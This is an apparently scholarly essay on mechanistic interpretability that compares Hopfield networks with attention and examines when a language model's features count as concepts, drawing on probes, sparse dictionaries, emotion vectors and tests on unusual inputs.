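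Attention follows the same rule. At each token position, an attention module computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key from each position it can read. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, which the module uses to average a third set of lists, the values. If the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns and β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, the weights are identical to those in the Hopfield update. If the values are also the same as the keys, the output is identical too.

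Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, describes the limits of this equivalence. Transformers usually learn separate keys and values, so the update need not lower any energy. They also add feedforward components and don't repeat the update.

The update does not always need to be repeated. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update comes very close to the fixed point if the stored patterns are well separated, as in the example with β = 10. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) likewise interprets each part of a layer as a single step towards lower energy, without repeated steps until the state settles. More steps can even do harm, as in a simplified case from *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025), where one step cleans up a noisy pattern but further steps shrink it towards zero.

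A bigger difference is that the room network kept its knowledge of rooms in its weights, while the stored patterns in a language model's attention are keys computed from the current text. These keys last only as long as the text does. If a passage mentions only an oven, there is no sink for attention to retrieve. A sink filled in by default has to come from what the model learned in training, so attention's link to Hopfield networks can't explain by itself how a language model would fill in the rest of a kitchen.

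### Looking for the constraints

In the room network, the weight between oven and sink reflected how often the two appeared together in the descriptions, and it also made each unit activate the other. In a language model, researchers have to establish the correlation and the causal effect separately.

Features that are active together could supply the record. Suppose that in 1,000 passages, features for ovens and sinks are both active in 80, only the oven feature in 20, only the sink feature in 40, and neither in 860. The 1986 formula then gives a weight of

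ln [(80 × 860) / (20 × 40)] = ln 86 ≈ 4.45

A researcher could calculate such weights for every pair of features and find groups that resemble the old schemata. But counts of words like "oven" and "sink" might give nearly the same groups, so the groups may reflect the passages more than the model. The dictionary can also distort the weights. For example, if an entry for galleys has absorbed the kitchen direction, the formula gives the galley and kitchen entries a negative weight even though they belong together.

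Evidence that features influence one another can come from attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. The method replaces a model's multi-layer perceptrons with transcoders, whose entries serve as features. For one prompt, it holds the attention weights and the rescaling fixed, so that the input to a feature *t* becomes a simple sum:

inputₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + biasₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature *s*, and wₛₜ is the strength of its effect on *t*. Each product aₛwₛₜ is an edge in the graph. If an oven feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 into a kitchen feature, its edge is +1.2. A desk feature with an activity of 1 and a weight of −0.5 has an edge of −0.5, so it partly suppresses the kitchen feature.

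This resembles the net input of a unit in the room network, but the edges run only forwards, from earlier features to later ones. The oven feature can promote the kitchen feature without the kitchen feature promoting it, so the graph lacks the symmetry that guaranteed the room network would settle. The graph also describes a single prompt, and because the attention weights are fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The transcoders' entries also leave out some of the activity. Researchers therefore check important edges by changing a feature in the original model.

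*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that suppression is common inside language models. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to add opposing vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction. The next layer also reinforced some directions while cancelling others.

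Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as each layer adding tentative features that the next layer may remove. Such corrections could explain some of the recovery that other researchers have seen after disturbances. They also mean that a feature found at one layer may be gone by the next. But the corrections appear on nearly all tokens, most often on numbers, dates and punctuation. The study does not connect them to constraints between concepts such as ovens and desks.

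A closer test would copy the 1986 experiment. A researcher could hold the oven feature on in a neutral passage about a room, then measure whether features for sinks and refrigerators become more active in later layers and whether the desk feature becomes less active. If both happen, the model has something like the constraints in the 1986 network. The researcher would still need to disturb the resulting activity pattern to find out whether it is stable.

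### The room network described three ways

The room network is small enough to describe with a probe, a sparse dictionary or a landscape, and each description leads to a different conclusion about an unusual room.

A probe for "kitchen" needs only the oven unit. Among the five default rooms, only the kitchen has an oven, so a weight of 1 on that unit and a threshold of 0.5 classify all five correctly. The probe detects a result of settling if the researcher clamped a refrigerator and the network added the oven, but it detects only the researcher's input if the researcher clamped the oven itself. Its accuracy is perfect in both cases. It would also classify a one-room flat with a bed and an oven as a kitchen, with the same score.

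A sparse dictionary can find the room types without labels. Its sparsity penalty is based on the sum of the strengths of the entries used. If each entry has length 1, using a separate entry for each of the default kitchen's 15 active units adds 15 to that sum, while using one entry for the whole kitchen adds √15, or about 3.9. Training on the five default patterns would therefore favour one entry for each room.

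This dictionary is poorly suited to describing the large bedroom that the network produced when researchers clamped both "bed" and "sofa". Combining half of the bedroom entry with half of the living-room entry gives a room that is partly medium and partly very large, but the network's room was large. Only the office is large among the five defaults, so adding a little of the office entry might improve the match. A researcher reading the labels would then conclude that the room was partly an office.

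The goodness landscape gives the correct size because it includes the effect of each descriptor on the others. It also predicts that if the refrigerator descriptor is switched off in the settled kitchen, it will come back on when the network runs. But not every stable blend is meaningful. Dehghani describes how a classical Hopfield network that stores three unrelated patterns can also settle into a mixture that matches each of them on three-quarters of its units.

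| | Probe for "kitchen" | Sparse dictionary | Goodness landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds | A boundary between kitchens and other rooms | An entry for each common type of room | Peaks for the rooms, with ridges and dips between them |
| Predicts | Whether people would label a pattern a kitchen | Which units tend to be on together | Defaults, blends and the effects of a disturbance |
| Leaves out | Whether the network uses the oven unit, and everything else in the room | How entries affect one another, and rooms missing from the training data | What the peaks represent |

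The landscape is the most informative of the three, but it requires every weight and a quantity that no update lowers. No such quantity is known for a whole language model, so researchers can only map small parts of the space, as Finlayson and colleagues did. To measure what such a map adds to a feature, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the difference between the average activity for the two languages. On text from ordinary websites, a fixed steering strength tuned on Wikipedia left 8.2 per cent of the predicted tokens in a language other than Chinese. Choosing the strength for each token so that its activity landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin reduced this to 6.6 per cent. The best possible strength for each token would have given 3.9 per cent. On new Wikipedia text the gain was smaller, from 11.2 to 10.6 per cent, so the basin helped more on text unlike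 that used for tuning.

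## Concept attribution: what a feature must do to count as a concept

Adding the right vector made Llama 3.1 8B write Chinese instead of English. Few people would conclude from this alone that the model has a concept of Chinese the way a linguist does. Whether that conclusion is ever justified depends on what a concept is, and engineers and philosophers define concepts differently.

### Units of meaning and abilities to think

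Interpretability researchers mostly use "concept" for a unit of meaning that people recognise, such as cats, sarcasm or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a language model, Steerling-8B, around this usage. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They trained a labelling system on the library and applied it to over a trillion tokens of text. They also gave the model a component with one direction for each concept.

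A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation pattern **h** with that token's list of weights **w**. If the pattern is a sum of concept directions **k**ᵢ with strengths cᵢ, plus a remainder **r** that no named concept covers, the score divides exactly:

**h** · **w** = c₁(**k**₁ · **w**) + c₂(**k**₂ · **w**) + … + **r** · **w**

If "kitchen" has a strength of 2 and its direction has a dot product of 0.6 with the weights for "kettle", the concept adds 1.2 to the score for "kettle", and changing the strength changes this score by a known amount. A concept in this sense is a label attached to a direction that the model uses.

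Philosophers usually require more. Those who take concepts to be abilities require at least an ability to sort, but in ordinary houses someone who only checks for an oven can sort kitchens from other rooms as well as anyone else. Unlike that person, someone who has the concept also infers that people prepare food in the room and that a fire could start there. But if a concept must play a role in inference, it is hard to decide which inferences matter. A chef and a plumber infer very different things from "this is a kitchen", and presumably they share the concept.

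Gareth Evans proposed a third requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G. For example, someone who can think that the galley is a kitchen and that the cellar is damp must also be able to think that the galley is damp or that the cellar is a kitchen, even if these thoughts are false or pointless. Evans allowed exceptions where the property doesn't suit the kind of thing, such as dampness and numbers.

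The constraint is a condition for a thought to have parts. If a creature could represent that the galley is damp, but not that anything else is damp or that the galley has any other property, we would have no reason to credit it with separate concepts of dampness and of the galley. To think of each of ten places as having each of ten properties, a thinker with separate concepts needs 20 of them, while a creature without them needs 100 unrelated states. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated a similar pattern of recombination as a fact about minds that connectionists had to explain, whereas Evans made recombination a condition for attributing concepts at all.

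### The argument from feature to concept

Someone who finds a feature labelled "kitchen" and concludes that the model has the concept of a kitchen is relying on an argument with several steps. Written out, it might run:

1. The feature carries information about whether a text concerns a kitchen.
2. The model uses that information to produce its output.
3. The feature tracks kitchens rather than something that usually accompanies them, so some of its activations count as errors.
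4. The feature combines with others across contexts, so the model can connect kitchens with whatever else it can represent.

Therefore, the model has the concept of a kitchen.

Steerling-8B satisfies the first two premises without establishing the others. It is trained to predict concept labels, and its architecture passes each concept's strength on to the output. But it also learns the labelling system's mistakes, and adding up separate contributions to the next token doesn't show whether the model can tell a damp kitchen from a kitchen next to a damp cellar.

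Even if a feature fails one of the tests, the model may still have the concept, because several features may represent it together. In one case, a feature for "short" absorbed the direction for words beginning with S, so the general feature for those words did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell it.

### Carrying information and using it

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the first two premises into tests. For information, she uses a probe's cross-entropy loss, which measures how much probability the probe fails to give to the correct label. On average, this loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains about the label once the activation pattern is known. The mutual information between a property Z and the activity **h** therefore has a lower limit:

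I(Z; **h**) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half the texts concern kitchens, the label's entropy H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss on new texts is 0.3 bits, the activity must carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a text concerns kitchens.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes some of the best evidence, which comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. Probes could read from the network's activity which squares held black tiles and which held white ones. The network's input was a list of moves and never showed the board, so the probes were reading information that the network had computed from the moves.

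Information alone still can't account for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one.

To test use, Harding asks researchers to change the activity so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. The output should then get worse in the way one would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent after "the man with the children". If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the two should end up at about 50 per cent each. If the model instead switches to "was", its prediction has got worse, but this doesn't show that it was using the subject's number.

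The Othello network passed a test of this kind. When researchers changed its activity from the pattern for a black tile on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, its moves became better suited to a board with a white tile there.

Nobody can meet Harding's conditions in full, because there are too many possible probes to train and too many other properties to check. An intervention meant to remove information about whether a noun is singular or plural could also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence, and researchers who hadn't thought to check this would attribute the effect to the wrong property. Harding treats her conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. Training more probes and checking more properties makes the evidence stronger, and how much is enough depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

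It can also be unclear which change in the output to expect. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) contrasts grammar with belief. A model that represents "people" as plural should predict "are" after it, but the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. True beliefs help a model both to inform a user and to deceive one, but the text it produces is different in each case. The concept "kitchen" is an intermediate case. Removing it should make a model less likely to mention kettles when describing a home, but nobody can say how much less likely, or what should change in a passage about property prices.

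### Errors

A feature can pass both tests and still have the wrong label. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built to read a model's beliefs. The probes were highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the datasets contained no negations. On one dataset of common facts, adding negated statements cut accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

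Testing the third premise therefore requires cases where the concept and its usual correlates do not occur together. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes are some of the best evidence that a feature can pass this test, because they kept working on negated statements whose truth did not track their likelihood.

Harding adds a way to test whether a particular activation is a mistake. In her hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher moves the activation towards "noun" and leaves other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. The corresponding test for a kitchen feature that responds to a chemistry laboratory is to move the activation away from "kitchen" and see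 whether the model stops describing people making lunch in the laboratory.

No finite set of test cases can rule out every other property that occurs alongside the concept. To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people can easily check such statements online. On those statements, a probe for "true and easily verified" would get the same score as a probe for truth. Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of two properties the activity represents if researchers can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

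An error also needs a standard of correctness. Harding takes hers from a task the researcher specifies, with a measure of better and worse outputs. Shea's four conditions similarly rely on what a network's designers mean by its outputs. If the task is to predict ordinary text, treating a laboratory as a kitchen is a mistake only if it makes the predictions worse. Philosophers also disagree about whether the result counts as a mistake when a mechanism works normally in misleading surroundings. Harding notes that some theories of representation usually count such a case as correct, so under those theories treating the laboratory as a kitchen would not be an error.

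### Combination

A kitchen feature can be active when the model processes a claim that a house has a kitchen, a denial of that claim or a question about it, so we can infer little from the feature about what the model is representing. Chalmers gives a more worrying example, in which concepts for killing and for humans are both active. The model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. He therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts that are active, from propositional interpretability, which identifies whole claims and the model's attitude to them.

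To test for combination, researchers can look for a mechanism that joins concepts and check whether it works for new pairs. Chalmers describes research by Jiahai Feng and colleagues on texts that say which person lives in which country. One probe detects the names in the model's activity and another detects the countries. A third, the binding probe, pairs each name with its country by comparing their patterns in a small part of activation space, where patterns that belong together have matching values.

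A simplified version needs only three numbers per pattern, with the first two for the item and the last for the binding:

| Item | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Greg | (1, 0, 0.7) |
| Italy | (0, 1, 0.7) |
| Anna | (2, 0, −0.4) |
| Japan | (0, 2, −0.4) |

The final numbers indicate that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in Japan. Swapping the final numbers of Italy and Japan would make the same four items represent Greg as living in Japan. The rest of the pattern for Italy is the same whoever lives there, which is close to what Evans required.

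This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, though it comes from regular sentences about a small invented world, and the researchers chose the categories in advance. Other experiments suggest that models combine concepts inconsistently. Researchers edited a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It then told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as it should if it had connected the two. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and Chalmers adds that it handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A person who thought the tower was in Rome would make all of these connections.

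An opponent could reply that the edit was crude, so a failure after it is weak evidence about the unedited model. People don't satisfy the generality constraint perfectly either, since they lose track of long or unfamiliar combinations. The constraint is about what a thinker can do in principle, which can't be determined from an 80 per cent success rate or a single failure.

### Four published standards

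Harding's three criteria, which she calls information, use and misrepresentation, match the first three premises. She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a definition. They apply to the parts of a system and don't require the system to have thoughts.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees. Accuracy means that the measured beliefs are correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence means that the beliefs fit together, so a model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and the same method should work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity means that the same way of reading beliefs works for every subject, including cities and numbers. Use means that the beliefs guide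 the output. In one illustration, a researcher pushes the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use.

Chalmers proposes a research programme rather than a checklist, with the aim of producing a "thought log" that lists a system's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers expects the theory behind such a log to draw on both information and use, because information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

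Barez and colleagues set standards for interpretability claims of every kind. Their five dimensions cover whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions (attribution faithfulness), how much of the behaviour the parts account for (completeness), whether the finding survives new random seeds and paraphrases (stability), whether the parts cause the behaviour (causal validity), and whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model (human interpretability). Causal validity has three scores. For a feature S and a behaviour B,

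necessity = 1 − (performance without S) / (original performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only S) / (original performance)

specificity = (effect of S on B) / (sum of its effects on B and on control behaviours)

Suppose a model scores 0.80 at predicting words in passages about kitchens, and removing the kitchen feature lowers the score to 0.60. The feature's necessity is the fraction of the score lost, 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. If removing the feature also lowers the score by 0.04 for offices and 0.01 for bathrooms, its specificity is the kitchen drop divided by the total drop, 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.

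| Standard | What it assesses | Conditions | Place of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Whether activity represents a property | Information, use, misrepresentation | Error must be possible |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Whether a representation resembles a belief | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity, use | No separate condition |
| Chalmers | Which claims a system represents, and with what attitude | Information and use, with facts about the environment | A demand on theories of content |
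| Barez and colleagues | Whether an interpretability claim has good support | Faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity, human interpretability | None |

The clearest disagreement is over Harding's criterion that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, since a model that represents truth can always assign a claim the wrong truth value. Yetman drops it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behaviour by itself.

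Herrmann and Levinstein's reason applies to states that mark claims as true, which come with a standard of correctness because a claim either is true or isn't. It doesn't extend to a direction in activation space that responds to kitchens and laboratories. That direction has no built-in standard, so it could equally be a kitchen detector that is wrong about laboratories or a correct detector of rooms with sinks and burners. The five dimensions of Barez and colleagues may not distinguish the two either. A feature for rooms with sinks and burners, wrongly labelled "kitchen", could score well on all five if the test passages described only ordinary homes, offices and bathrooms. Attributing a concept therefore requires something like Harding's third criterion.

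Yetman also objects that Harding makes attributions less general by tying representation to a task. The same activity might count as representing a noun's number in one task and not in another. This matters little when explaining one error in BERT. It matters more for concepts, since anyone who has the concept of a kitchen can use it when buying a house and when writing a recipe. Results from one task can support the first three premises, but the fourth needs results from several.

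Finally, some of the conditions concern the researchers as much as the model. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would fail the condition with today's probes and might pass it with better ones, even though the model hadn't changed. Human interpretability likewise measures how much an explanation helps people. These conditions give good reasons to trust or distrust an attribution, but whether a model has a concept doesn't depend on how good the available probes are.

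### Emotion vectors

Emotions in language models are a useful case for the four premises because researchers have studied them with both probes and steering. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) averaged residual stream activity for each emotion across groups of examples, subtracted the overall average, and scaled each result to length 1. This gave one vector per emotion at every layer.

Because the overall average is subtracted, each vector describes how an emotion differs from the others in the set. If the average patterns for anger and joy are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the overall average is (2, 2) and the anger vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). Adding fear, with an average of (2, −1), moves the overall average to (2, 1) and changes the anger vector to (1, 0), even though the model hasn't changed.

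A linear probe separated the emotions perfectly (F1 score of 1.0) from layer 0 onwards. To test the vectors' effects, the researchers shifted the activity at the last token of the user's message towards a chosen emotion, using new combinations of a scenario and an event. The output expressed that emotion in 91.22 per cent of cases.

The first premise therefore has support, but the probe's perfect score at the first layer is a reason for caution. A single layer can do little processing, so the probe may be detecting emotional words in the prompt more or less directly. A classifier trained on the wording alone, like those Garg used as a baseline, would show how much of the score the wording explains.

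As with the truth directions, the steering result supports only part of the second premise, because the model may not rely on the vectors when nobody intervenes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the quality of the text matters too. When researchers moved activity along a line between joy and anger, three raters who didn't know the direction of the change agreed unanimously that the tone had shifted as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. A detour through a neutral state made the words better formed without making the text coherent. Someone who understands anger can write a cold, precise letter of complaint, so a direction that yields only broken swearing may be closer to the vocabulary of anger than to the concept. Alternatively, the steering may have taken the activity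 outside its normal range.

That uncertainty concerns the third premise, which the steering scores barely test. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which tries to reproduce an earlier study's results in a version of Google's Gemma, acknowledges that its vectors may not capture "all or only" the intended emotions. It also cites a study in which the strength of one recovered dimension, arousal, depended on the collection of texts used. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a design better suited to the problem, which derives emotion vectors from images as well as stories and tests whether steering transfers from one to the other. If a vector derived from images made a story angrier, it could hardly just reflect angry words in the stories.

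The 91.22 per cent result is encouraging for the fourth premise because the situations were new. But the output only had to express an emotion, and a concept of anger also has to apply to other people. To understand "Anna is furious that Ben is happy", a reader has to attach each emotion to the right person and infer that Anna may have a grievance. The tone of a model's output doesn't show whether the model can do this. A test in the style of Feng and colleagues would look for the binding between Anna and anger, swap it so that anger is bound to Ben, and check whether the model then predicts that Ben will slam the door.

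### Three views of what a feature is

On the most direct view, a feature that passes the tests is the concept. In Steerling-8B, the "kitchen" direction does everything an engineer could ask of a concept, and it seems pointless to look for something more behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this view a more general foundation, though they don't equate features with concepts. They argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. If so, researchers discover a model's variables rather than invent them.

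*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that people use the word "feature" for two different things and confuse them. Sometimes it means the vehicle, which is the direction or pattern inside the model, and sometimes the content, which is what that direction represents. A direction has a length and a position in a layer, but the property of being a kitchen has neither. Someone who holds the direct view can reasonably reply that the direction is the vehicle of the model's concept, but this gives up the claim that the direction is the concept. Two models can then share a concept without sharing any direction, and the evidence that dictionaries change from one training run to the next makes it doubtful that a single direction is always the right vehicle.

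A more cautious view treats the concept as an approximate description of what the features do. This was Smolensky's view of schemata, and Dennett's test for real patterns fits it well. Williams and colleagues support a version of it. Biologists describe both a neuron's firing as a step in a brain mechanism and the ion channels that produce the firing, without arguing about which description is the true one. In the same way, a broad "kitchen" feature and its narrower parts may each be the right description for some purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly hold that the requirements for belief come in degrees.

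The trouble with this view is that usefulness depends on the user. The label "kitchen" might be good enough for someone editing recipes but dangerous for someone checking a fire-safety system, and neither has learned whether the model has the concept. Defenders of the view can answer by stating the purpose and the range of inputs for which they have tested the label. This replaces the question of whether the model has the concept with the question of how far the description can be trusted, which researchers can at least measure.

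According to the third view, studying a model's insides could not settle the matter alone, because content depends partly on things outside the model. Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1975 by imagining a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could match a person on Earth in every relevant internal respect and still mean something different by "water". Chalmers's programme therefore allows an interpreter to use facts about the environment as well as the algorithm. Donald Davidson left mechanisms out entirely and based interpretation on behaviour.

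Harding deliberately leaves this problem aside. She argues that even if language models can represent the world, researchers still have to find out which features of it a given model represents. Even if models can't represent the world, she adds, people will still need a principled account of why explanations in terms of representation work. She also reports Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that a model can represent things beyond language only if its task involves the world, which some forms of later training may ensure.

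The third view is persuasive about what fixes content, but researchers still need internal evidence. From test answers alone, they might not be able to tell whether a model joins "kitchen" to "damp" through a general mechanism or has memorised thousands of sentences about damp kitchens. How much the outside world matters depends on the concept. Researchers have the full input, which settles whether a noun is plural. But whether a ship's galley is a kitchen depends on what people do in it, which a language model trained only on text learns about from what people have written.

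## Unusual inputs: where concept attribution fails

A feature labelled "kitchen" may instead track rooms with ovens. The two labels make the same predictions on ordinary passages, so most of the evidence about which concept a model has comes from unusual inputs.

### Four kinds of unusual input

An input can be unusual because it is far from the training data, combines familiar parts in a new way, or has parts that contradict one another. Researchers may also build an input to separate a concept from the things that usually accompany it. Each kind of input tests a different premise of the argument from feature to concept.

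| Kind of input | Example for "kitchen" | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the training data | A passage about a kitchen with a typing error in every other word | The feature carries information about kitchens |
| New combination of familiar parts | A kitchen in a lighthouse | The feature combines with others across contexts |
| Inconsistent | A "kitchen" that contains only desks and a photocopier | The model uses the information |
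| Built to separate the concept from its correlates | A laboratory with sinks and burners, or a kitchen with neither | The feature tracks kitchens rather than what usually goes with them |

Inconsistent inputs help test whether a model uses a feature because they remove redundant clues. In an ordinary passage, the word "kitchen", the oven and the cooking all suggest the same continuation, so removing the kitchen feature may change nothing even if the model normally relies on it. If the text says "kitchen" but describes desks and a photocopier, the clues conflict, and a researcher can weaken the kitchen feature and see whether the prediction moves from kettles to printers. The 1984 circuit model is a simple precedent, since its answers to inconsistent problems showed which laws they violated and which they still satisfied.

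New combinations are harder to score because scoring requires a known right answer. When researchers gave the room network a bed and a sofa, it produced a large bedroom, and nobody could say whether that was correct.

The kinds of unusual input overlap. A French translation of an English passage about living rooms may be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on English, and it also refers to living rooms without using the words "living room".

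### One neuron, several meanings

An early warning came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021). The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one dataset shared an obvious theme, but in another dataset the same neuron's top sentences shared a different, equally obvious theme. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes these apparent meanings as artefacts of running the model on a particular dataset.

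Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 0.7 for passages about either food or ships, and 1.4 for passages about both. In a collection of recipes, the passages that activate it most are all about food. In a collection of ships' logs that never mention meals, they are all about ships. In a collection with both subjects, they are about ships' galleys. Three researchers, each using a different collection, could label the neuron "food", "ship" and "galley", and each could show a page of convincing examples. Each label would fairly summarize the passages behind it but fail outside that collection.

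Dictionary entries can mislead in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model describe entries from a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and it described one as responding to names of researchers and scientific authors. But on a dataset of places around the world, that entry separated places in Italy from the rest with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers concluded that the entry responds to Italian things. Perhaps the passages the model used to write its description contained many Italian surnames.

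### Truth probes on unfamiliar statements

When a probe fails on unusual inputs, the model may have lost the information, or the probe may have learned a boundary that only suits ordinary inputs. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish these explanations by training and testing new probes on altered versions of true and false statements. If a new probe also fails, the original probe's boundary can't be the only problem.

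They altered the statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)]

Here N is the number of tokens in the statement, and P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gives to token *i*. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For one family of models with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how often the statement's phrases appeared in that data.

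The researchers tested ten models with a linear probe, a non-linear probe and direct questioning. For direct questioning, they showed the model six examples, asked whether a statement was true, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false". On simple statements about cities, animals and similar subjects, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three got worse as perplexity rose. Direct questioning declined fastest, with a slope of −0.64, against −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one. The researchers call these slopes standardised, but some of their other slopes are steeper than −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor. The slopes are therefore safer for ranking the methods than for measuring how much each declined.

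As the wording of questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, became more unusual, AUC fell about as steeply for questions the model answered correctly in their ordinary wording as for the full set. Sociology was fairly robust, while world history started with a high AUC that then fell sharply. Greater familiarity did not explain the difference between subjects, because some with low perplexity were among the most fragile.

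By contrast, new probes worked about as well on negated statements as on the originals. So when Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negations, as Herrmann and Levinstein described, the fault was probably in those probes rather than in the model.

For the other changes, Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to its training text. The decline in the model's own verdicts supports this, since a flaw in the probes could not cause it. But typing errors can remove information from the statement. If "Mali" becomes "Bali", the statement is no longer about Mali. The probes also read activity only at the last token, and a change of word order may leave the relevant information at another token.

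The effect of model size also calls for caution. The non-linear probe's performance declined fastest on the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53), and barely declined on Gemma 3 4B (−0.07). Yet the Llama models' own verdicts became slightly more robust with size. Larger models have longer activation patterns, so a probe has more weights to fit from the same number of statements. This may explain part of the sharp decline on the 70B model.

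### Dictionary entries on shifted data

If dictionary entries correspond to a model's concepts, a probe that uses only a few relevant entries should cope well with unusual inputs, because it has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by training probes on ordinary examples from eight datasets, then testing them on 300 altered examples per dataset. In three datasets, the altered examples were in a different language; in another three, names were changed or historical figures were replaced with cartoon characters; and in the last two, the examples were harder versions of grammar and logic tests. Logistic probes on the raw activity generally did better than probes on dictionary entries.

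One dataset consisted of English sentences labelled by whether they contained the phrase "living room". A single entry, described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUC of 0.99. After the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. When they translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the entry was most active for the English version and inactive for the French one.

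The probe might also have relied on irrelevant entries that happened to fit the English data. To check this, the researchers had a language model rank eight entries by relevance, based on their descriptions. Dropping the less relevant ones raised the AUC on French by only 0.024. The descriptions were also a poor guide to how an entry would perform in another language, so the ranking was unreliable. The entry ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had an AUC of 0.648 on French, slightly above the living-room entry's 0.640.

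Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a more abstract concept, harmful intent in a user's request. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. They also included harmless tasks about alarming text, such as listing synonyms for its key words, to test whether the probes detected harmful intent or just harmful vocabulary.

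A linear probe on the raw activity scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. No single entry in the autoencoder's dictionary could fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 entries could, but it did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. This lowered AUC by 0.0018 on ordinary test prompts and by 0.048, more than 25 times as much, on the new prompts. The autoencoder had discarded information that made little difference on ordinary inputs but mattered on unusual ones. This fits the results of Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, where most dictionaries recovered only a small share of the known features, and nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

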